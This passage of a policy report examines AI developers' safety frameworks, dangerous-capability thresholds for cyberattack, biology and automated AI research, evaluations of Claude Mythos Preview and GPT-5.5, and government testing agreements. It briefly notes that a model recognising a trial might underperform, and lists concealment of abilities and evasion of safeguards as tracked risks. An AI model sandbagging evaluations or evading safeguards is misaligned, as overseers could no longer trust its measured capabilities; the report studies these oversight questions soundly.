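The equivalence depends on reading "several" as three and using the same normal pace for both companies. If "several" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 24 extra months of progress, twice as many as Anthropic's. Even with both assumptions, a company that advanced at three times the normal pace for a year would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

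Anthropic has also since changed its side of the comparison. In version 3.4, the pace must be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress ran out, so that the overall pace stayed constant, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It wants to capture runaway acceleration, and a constant pace gives less reason to expect that. A company concerned about how much research already depends on AI might decide otherwise. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

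### Tests, cut-offs and consequences

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly leave the test and the cut-off out of their policies. OpenAI's policy does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In October 2024, it stopped relying on prespecified tests and began to require an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

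Some cut-offs exist inside the companies. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic compared people's plans for a biological protocol with and without its models. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold increase that Anthropic had registered in advance as a signal. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals and the samples were small, so neither the near miss nor the decline means much. A model that recognised the trial might also have underperformed. The trial still shows that a company can set a numerical threshold in advance, but no other developer runs it and outsiders cannot repeat it.

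The companies also respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI must secure a model at the High level before deploying it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. For its lower biological threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters on dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security for the model's weights. Google DeepMind links its AI research threshold to a level of security. None of the three has agreed that the others' responses would be enough.

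### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and their co-authors, all from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the same twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave every company a score, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

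Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8. The median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score a company would get if it matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
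| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Thresholds belong to the last group, which has the lowest ceiling. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, because the frameworks rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Governance has the widest gap between ceiling and median, perhaps because companies can copy its practices from other industries, while methods of risk analysis are still being developed. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most companies also scored near zero for looking for risks not yet identified.

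These percentages depend a good deal on the criteria, which come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the graders, had published with others. A low score therefore partly reflects how far a company's commitments differ from SaferAI's own recommendations. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they graded whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that a company may do more or less in practice than it writes. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The peer ceiling is more persuasive than the absolute scores because at least one company has already made each commitment it counts, so a competitor would have difficulty arguing that the commitment is impractical.

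They graded the late-2025 versions of the frameworks and reported that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clear justification. The largest revision came two months later.

### Anthropic's rewrite and the clauses on marginal risk

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Earlier versions had committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pause if it could not. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company expects to carry out its own plans regardless of what others do, but says it cannot commit to following the stricter recommendations unilaterally.

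The policy still includes two conditional promises to delay. Both apply only if Anthropic develops a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them. A model that has crossed only a biological threshold triggers neither promise, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

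This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Freshfields mentions no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that each signatory decides which risks are intolerable, and that adding a little to a risk other models already pose is not intolerable. But that reading of the commitments would allow almost any threshold.

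Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, with competitors' models as the baseline, even when it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI also uses marginal risk to take account of other developers' behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, according to the press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

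Several of the thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools of 2021, Anthropic measures its upper biological level against the models of 2023, and Google DeepMind measures cyber uplift against a world without generative AI. A model's ability therefore counts in full even if rival models share it. The marginal-risk clauses let the company take those rivals into account later, when it decides what crossing the threshold requires. A company can therefore release a model that meets its own definition of dangerous because other dangerous models are already on the market.

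### Whether revision empties the thresholds

Critics argue that a threshold means little if the company that wrote it can change it or exempt itself from the consequences. Stelling and colleagues find that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave the main decisions to the companies. They also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards together. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's April 2025 revision on similar grounds, writing that "Reality does not grade on a curve."

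Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded important risk areas and that its list of changes was incomplete. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. It places autonomous replication, concealment of abilities and evasion of safeguards among "research categories", for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. Anthropic had made a related change in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Self-replication was one of the five areas in the White House commitments, but two of the companies that made those commitments no longer treat it as a trigger for safeguards in its own right.

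The companies reply that the early wording was often wrong and that keeping it would have been worse than changing it. Google DeepMind called its first framework "exploratory" and expected it to change significantly. Anthropic says that autonomous replication at the levels it first considered would not have justified the safeguards it triggered. It has also corrected ambiguities. Its formula for automated research in version 3.0, compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant either faster progress or more productive researchers. Doubling what researchers produce need not double the pace of the field. Version 3.1 specified faster progress.

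Anthropic defends the larger change in February 2026 with an argument about collective action. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the leading models or influence the rest. This is a serious reason not to make an unconditional promise, but by the company's own account the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up a firm commitment in advance because it thought keeping it might one day do harm, and every other developer can make the same argument about its own commitments.

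The timing of several revisions supports the critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its AI research thresholds, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The rewrite followed two weeks later. Anthropic changed the upper biological threshold the month after it conceded that many models met the literal wording. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, the same month it first treated a model as having crossed the biological threshold that requires ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said such attackers mattered little to the threats in question, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it came into use.

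Not every revision weakened the commitments. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it listed its lapses under the old one, including an evaluation three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It publishes each version with a list of changes and reasons, which allows outsiders to criticise the company in detail.

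Timing alone cannot settle the dispute, because a company usually discovers that a threshold is badly worded when a model comes close to it, which is also when the threshold begins to cost the company money. An honest correction and a convenient one would therefore happen at about the same time, and might use the same words. An outsider with the power to refuse changes could help to tell them apart, but at Anthropic the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Google DeepMind's framework also relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The Seoul commitments did not give governments or the other signatories a say in such changes, although legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since based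 rules on these frameworks.

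## Attempts at a common threshold, tested on two models of April 2026

The Seoul commitments left each company to write its own thresholds, but the leading developers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that could have agreed on common ones. In June 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six had published safety frameworks. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* lists common approaches to cyber thresholds as an aim, and its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* also lists standardized evaluation protocols.

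### What the forum's members agree on

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of risks that belong in a safety framework: the model makes the harm easier than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too suddenly to stop or be impossible to reverse. Every member's framework covers at least two of the forum's three consensus domains (weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour).

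The members also all follow two steps: they determine whether a model reaches a capability threshold, then judge the remaining risk. At the second step, Meta, for example, considers whether it will keep the model closed, release it to a limited group or publish its weights. Two companies could therefore agree about what a model can do and still make opposite decisions about releasing it.

The forum lets its members set their own numerical definitions of severe harm. It acknowledges that developers have no standard one, and mentions tens of billions of dollars in damage only to indicate scale. Members also choose the baseline against which they judge a model. In mid-2025, Anthropic first compared a model with what was possible in 2023, Microsoft compared a model with the tools available at the time, and Meta considered only outcomes that existing tools, including rivals' models, could not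 already produce.

The forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their safeguards as strict as the current industry norm and share enough information for others to compare them. That would make the consequences more similar across developers without a common threshold, but it would leave the norm wherever the companies had set it.

Other papers from the Frontier Model Forum describe the difficulty more than they resolve it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls setting thresholds challenging, and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes the same point about biology. The forum's first report on a single domain, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, appeared on 13 February 2026 and said that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Eleven days later Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its Responsible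 Scaling Policy, and the forum could not hold it to the consensus.

The Frontier Model Forum has not visibly moved closer to common thresholds since then, either. Its *Publications* list includes issue briefs from May to July 2026 on incident reporting, the security of AI agents, evaluations in several languages, and biological tools, but none on thresholds.

### Plans for a standards body

Within five weeks in mid-2026, the heads of three member companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, each published a plan for an organisation with more authority. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify that companies met them and restrict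 access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release.

A body of that kind could impose one test, one cut-off and one consequence on every developer. The companies began to build a weaker version. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They based the plan on FINRA, through which the American securities industry oversees its own brokers, and which answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the companies had at first wanted federal oversight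 too. By 24 September they were planning to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

An article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarizes the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation.

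Those benchmarks would give the industry a common way to select models for testing, but not necessarily a common definition of danger. The 2023 executive order also selected models by a common measure, the amount of computation, and did not specify which test result should stop a release. The planners had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations.

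Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree on when to withhold products may look like a cartel. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let the leading companies coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A standard that only the largest developers could afford to meet would protect them from competition, whatever their motives. Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or legislation, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

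Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with eight other companies and six governments. The signatories agree to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

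### Danger as expected harm

While the companies discussed who should set a common threshold, Anterola and colleagues tried to write one. They wanted a minimum that every company would accept and a shared way to measure it, though any company could still adopt a stricter threshold. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a model helps a person do harm, they started with expected harm.

For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They apply this formula once without AI and once with it, subtract the first result from the second, and add up the differences for all kinds of attack.

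Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is 20 × $5 million, or $100 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm becomes 30 × $5 million, or $150 million, so the model adds $50 million. A model can also add harm by attracting more attackers. If attempts also rise to 1,200, the expected harm is $180 million, and the model adds $80 million.

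The result also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues use a public API as their baseline, where any customer can send the model requests over the internet, and multiply the added harm by a factor for each other form of release. For attackers in the middle of their five tiers of skill, the factor is 2 if the developer publishes the weights, 0.55 if it filters requests, and 0.009 if it serves only vetted customers. The $50 million in the example would become $100 million with published weights, $27.5 million with filtering, and $450,000 with only vetted customers.

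A single calculation covers both the model's ability and the developer's safeguards, which is an advantage over most of the companies' thresholds, which describe only what a model can do. The calculation could show that a model is too dangerous to publish but safe enough for a few customers. It would also let an auditor compare a company that relies on filters with one that relies on vetting, but the auditor would need to know how well each safeguard works.

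### The estimate for cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to a model with the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. They divided cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to strategic attacks on countries. Under their central assumptions, such a model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public API.

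| Form of release | Multiplier, by type of attacker | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compared these figures with $1 billion, the damage at which California's frontier AI law treats an incident as catastrophic. To stay below that amount, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what a public API allows. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law concerns a single incident and their estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

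Only some of the inputs come from outside evidence. An earlier study put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure in the table rises or falls in proportion to that total. The success rate for attacks on large companies comes from tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which evaluators measure how far a model can carry an attack. Anterola and colleagues chose nearly everything else themselves:

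- how the $500 billion divides among the ten kinds of attack
- how many additional attempts AI would cause
- the success rates for the other kinds of attack
- all the multipliers for the form of release

They describe these inputs as illustrative and advise against using them for release decisions without independent validation. They also assume that AI does nothing for defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from less skilled attackers, the total for a public API would fall to $30.7 billion.

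Even with better inputs, the estimate would be a poor way to tell dangerous models from others. About 73 per cent of the total comes from less skilled attackers, and that part is the same whether or not the model can break into a company network on its own. A model that failed every run on the range would still be estimated to add $49.9 billion in harm, almost 50 times the reference amount. Anterola and colleagues limit their strong claim to the public API, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest total for cybercrime. That is true on their assumptions, but it would also be true of much weaker models.

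The calculation also leaves out the rise in existing attackers' success rates, which the formula includes. It counts only the new attempts that AI brings about, so it would add nothing for the 1,000 attackers in the example whose success rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent. If existing attackers in the three lower tiers all reached the success rates that Anterola and colleagues give to new ones, the same inputs would produce about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion. That figure is too high, because not every attacker would use the model, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on whether existing attackers' higher success rates are counted.

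### A cut-off on a cyber range

Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on a test, not on the dollar figures. The test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network that a model must take over in 32 steps. Under their proposal, a developer must add safeguards if its model completes all 32 steps in at least one of a fixed number of runs. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and every model uses the same supporting software.

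They prefer this cut-off to a success rate of, say, 5 per cent because it is easier to defend. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, so the first completions marked a clear change in what models could do, whereas someone who proposed 5 per cent would have to explain why 4 was acceptable. The cut-off has to include a token budget because success rates keep rising as the budget grows, and a model that fails every run at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

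This is much closer to a complete definition than anything the forum has published. It has a domain, a threshold, a test and a cut-off, all public. The consequence is still vague, since "enhanced safeguards" could mean almost anything, and no organisation has the power to impose it. An outside evaluator could check the range result, but would need data from the developer to check how well it vets customers or catches misuse.

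Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. This requirement changes nothing and needs repair, because a single success always meets it with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent, assuming the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

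That may not matter much, because a model that has completed the attack once is capable of it. It would be a more serious error to clear a capable model that happened to fail. By the same method, ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31 per cent. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list models that failed all ten runs as succeeding less than 5 per cent of the time. Anyone who adopted their cut-off would need many more runs before treating zero successes as reassuring.

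### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons but did not arrive at a cut-off. For cybercrime, breach reports and cyber ranges supply at least rough evidence on attempts, success and harm. The number of attempts at sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero, and nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds. Experts can estimate the chances, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

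Existing tests cover only parts of the problem. Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning, and on a test of practical virology knowledge the best model scores about 52 per cent, compared with 22 for experts. But a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with the language models of the time and plans made with the internet alone. No published test is at once hard enough for current models, validated by several organisations and complete from planning to use. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest, but other organisations can't repeat them.

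The structure of an attack also makes test scores hard to interpret. An attacker must succeed at a series of stages, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If planning succeeds half the time and the practical stages together succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the overall chance is 1 in 2,000. A model that made planning perfect would raise it only to 1 in 1,000.

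That increase is tiny in absolute terms, but it is a doubling, which Anterola and colleagues suggest as one possible cut-off. They would therefore require the improvement to come mainly from the practical stages, where tests are weakest. They call the result a specification for a future threshold, because the estimates it requires don't yet exist. They also warn that automated laboratories and specialized design tools are making some practical stages easier, so the protection those stages provide may not last.

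The three leading companies already describe the lower threshold in this domain in similar terms, so better wording would not help much. They lack a test that would show when a model had reached it.

### A threshold for the pace of AI research

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead. They start from the three companies' thresholds and look for one that all of them could accept. They propose that a model crosses the threshold if it causes at least three months of progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend.

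To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They divide the rise in a company's score between two of its leading models by the time between the releases, then compare the result with the company's earlier pace. The earlier period must stay fixed, because if it moved forward each year, steadily accelerating progress would keep raising the trend and a model might never appear to break it.

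They tried this on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 61 days older, so they compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. The score had risen from 145 to 161, or 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had risen by 16.4 points a year. The new pace was 2.66 times the old one, well short of five times.

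The same result is less reassuring under Anthropic's own threshold, which requires twice the expected pace. Mythos Preview exceeded that pace, but over 134 days rather than a full year, and Anthropic also requires AI to be a plausible cause of most of the acceleration. In those 134 days, the company gained about 10 points more than it would have at its earlier pace. A full year at double the earlier pace would have gained it 16.4 more. Building a common threshold from existing policies has a weakness, because the threshold every company can accept will tend to be the one that takes effect last.

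There are other reasons for caution. The scores come from a version of the index that Anthropic compiled from benchmarks it chose, and Anterola and colleagues read them from a document that does not give exact values. The method cannot show whether AI, more computing power or more staff caused the acceleration. It is also backward-looking, because a model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help.

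### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI and Anthropic had no common cyber threshold when each released a model in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and classified it as High for cyber capability. The company added safeguards, started a "Trusted Access" programme and published its test results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had appeared 16 days earlier and did at least as well on "The Last Ones", but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold.

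Published results for each model differ. UK AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's system card gave 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports UK AISI's May results as 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues combined the later figure for Mythos Preview with the earlier one for GPT-5.5.

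| Source of the result | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, April | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| OpenAI's system card, April | Not given | 2 of 10 |
| UK AISI, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Anterola and colleagues, July | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The higher score for Mythos Preview in May may reflect a newer version of the model, chance or both. The gap between the two models could also be partly due to chance. If they were equally capable and completed nine runs between them, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 37 per cent of the time. Anterola and colleagues use 6 and 2, for which the figure is 17 per cent. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 runs. No model had solved that range before, so the result is some evidence in favour of Mythos Preview.

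Anterola and colleagues also list an average of 22 steps out of 32 for both models. If Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six runs, its other four runs must have averaged only 7 steps, less than half the average for the older Opus 4.6. The average and the number of completions therefore probably come from different evaluations.

These discrepancies do not change the outcome under the proposed cut-off. Both models completed the range at least twice in every version of the results, so both companies would have had to add safeguards. With a cut-off of 5 in 10, the outcome for Mythos Preview would have depended on the source, since it would have stayed below the cut-off in April and exceeded it in May. GPT-5.5 would have stayed below it throughout.

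Anterola and colleagues conclude that the companies responded differently because only one had a formal cyber threshold. That overstates the practical difference, because Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview anyway. The estimate of $67.9 billion therefore applies to a public release that Anthropic did not make in April.

The companies differed more in their commitments. OpenAI's policy called for safeguards once the company classified the model as High, so critics could have accused OpenAI of breaking its own rule if it had added none. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require limits on access for cyber reasons. It also didn't specify how capable the next model would have to be for Anthropic to limit access again, or what would justify lifting the limits. A company can act cautiously without a threshold, but outsiders then have no standard for predicting or checking its decisions.

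The contrast also shows that a common test can exist without a common definition of dangerous capability. OpenAI's system card and UK AISI's reports gave roughly comparable results on "The Last Ones", but they did not specify how many completions would be too many for either company's model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the upper cyber level

In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework still had no equivalent level.

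The proposed common cut-off would not have closed this gap. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had already reached it in April, so it cannot distinguish them from a more capable successor. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for models that find and exploit real software flaws or break into well-defended targets without help. They name a possible benchmark for the first ability but set no cut-off for either, and they consider a common version of OpenAI's Critical level out of reach for now.

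## Testing agreements with the US and UK government institutes

A tester can compare models from rival companies, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, only if both companies give it access. The American and British governments have each set up an institute to do such testing, but neither can compel a company to hand over a model before release, so both depend on agreements.

### The American agreements

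The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced its first two agreements on 29 August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what the parties intend to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to collaborate closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

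The announcement doesn't define "major" models or specify how long before release a company should provide one. The only result of testing it provides for is feedback, which the company may ignore.

NIST presented the agreements as building on President Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments of 2023. President Trump revoked the order less than five months after the agreements were announced, but they remained in effect. He could end a reporting requirement on his own, whereas the companies and the institute both had reasons to keep working together.

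The new administration did change the institute's purpose. On 3 June 2025, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) records, Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI several tasks:

- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
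- concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems
- assess the state of international competition in AI
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"

The domains in this list are familiar from 2023. The list omits automated AI research, which the institute tested for in 2024, though the words "such as" would allow CAISI to continue that testing. The word "demonstrable" could make it harder to justify, because the risk of runaway AI research is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The last task bears on whether voluntary agreements lead to law. CAISI runs America's voluntary tests and must also resist foreign rules that it considers excessive, so the administration seems to regard voluntary testing partly as an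 alternative to regulation.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) called the new name a mark of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Later events partly support both views, because the testing continued and grew while the government rewrote the terms.

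On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies those partnerships as the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI then had agreements with five developers. Amazon and Meta, which had both signed the White House commitments, appear in neither announcement.

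The table sets out what NIST disclosed in May 2026 and what it left out.

| Subject | In the announcement | Not in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Testing before and after release, joint research, work in classified settings | The text of the agreements, or what changed when CAISI renegotiated them |
| Evaluations | More than 40, some of them on models still unreleased | The list of models and the results |
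| Safeguards | Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed | Which developers did so, and for which models |
| Testers | Experts from several agencies give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce and may take part in tests | Which agencies tested what |

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, and a company will not share an unreleased model if the tester publishes its weaknesses first. But outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI asks the same of all five developers, or whether the renegotiation weakened or strengthened the institute's access.

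### Access to models in Britain

UK AISI has argued with companies about access to their models since the Bletchley summit of November 2023. At the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release, but the published statement did not commit any company to provide a model.

In February 2024 the Financial Times quoted unnamed sources close to the companies, who noted that UK AISI's tests did not legally require anyone to change or delay a product. China Daily reported that they also urged the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice". Both accounts could be true, because agreeing to a test does not commit a company to delay a release until the results are ready.

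According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico then reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without first giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

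Access improved during 2024. In May the AI Security Institute reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release. By November it had tested 16 models, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). Officials told Hersey that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". They wanted to work with more companies and expected the government's promised legislation to make this easier. Almost two years later, Britain's AI minister was still defending the voluntary arrangement.

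Google DeepMind, which Politico had described as the one company that cooperated from the start, caused the next dispute. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model card, which describes a model and its tests, 22 days later. The card had only a brief section on safety, and details of particular evaluations followed on 28 April. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its safety commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google DeepMind said that it had shared the model with UK AISI, but it had not done so before release.

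In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

Companies decided whether to give access release by release, so past cooperation was a poor guide to what a company would do with its next model. The lawmakers could respond to Gemini 2.5 Pro only with a letter. The institutes can still offer companies expertise in return for access. The National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security helped the American institute test OpenAI's o1, and few companies could hire that expertise themselves.

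### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The most detailed public evidence of what these agreements produce comes from two tests in late 2024. Britain and the United States had signed an agreement that April on joint testing and staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). Their institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each company their findings before release and published reports about two to four weeks after it.

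These exercises were only partly joint, since each institute ran its own tests but the two worked together on the methods and on interpreting the results. They tested both the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development. For Claude, they also tested whether the safeguards held. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compares o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Claude.

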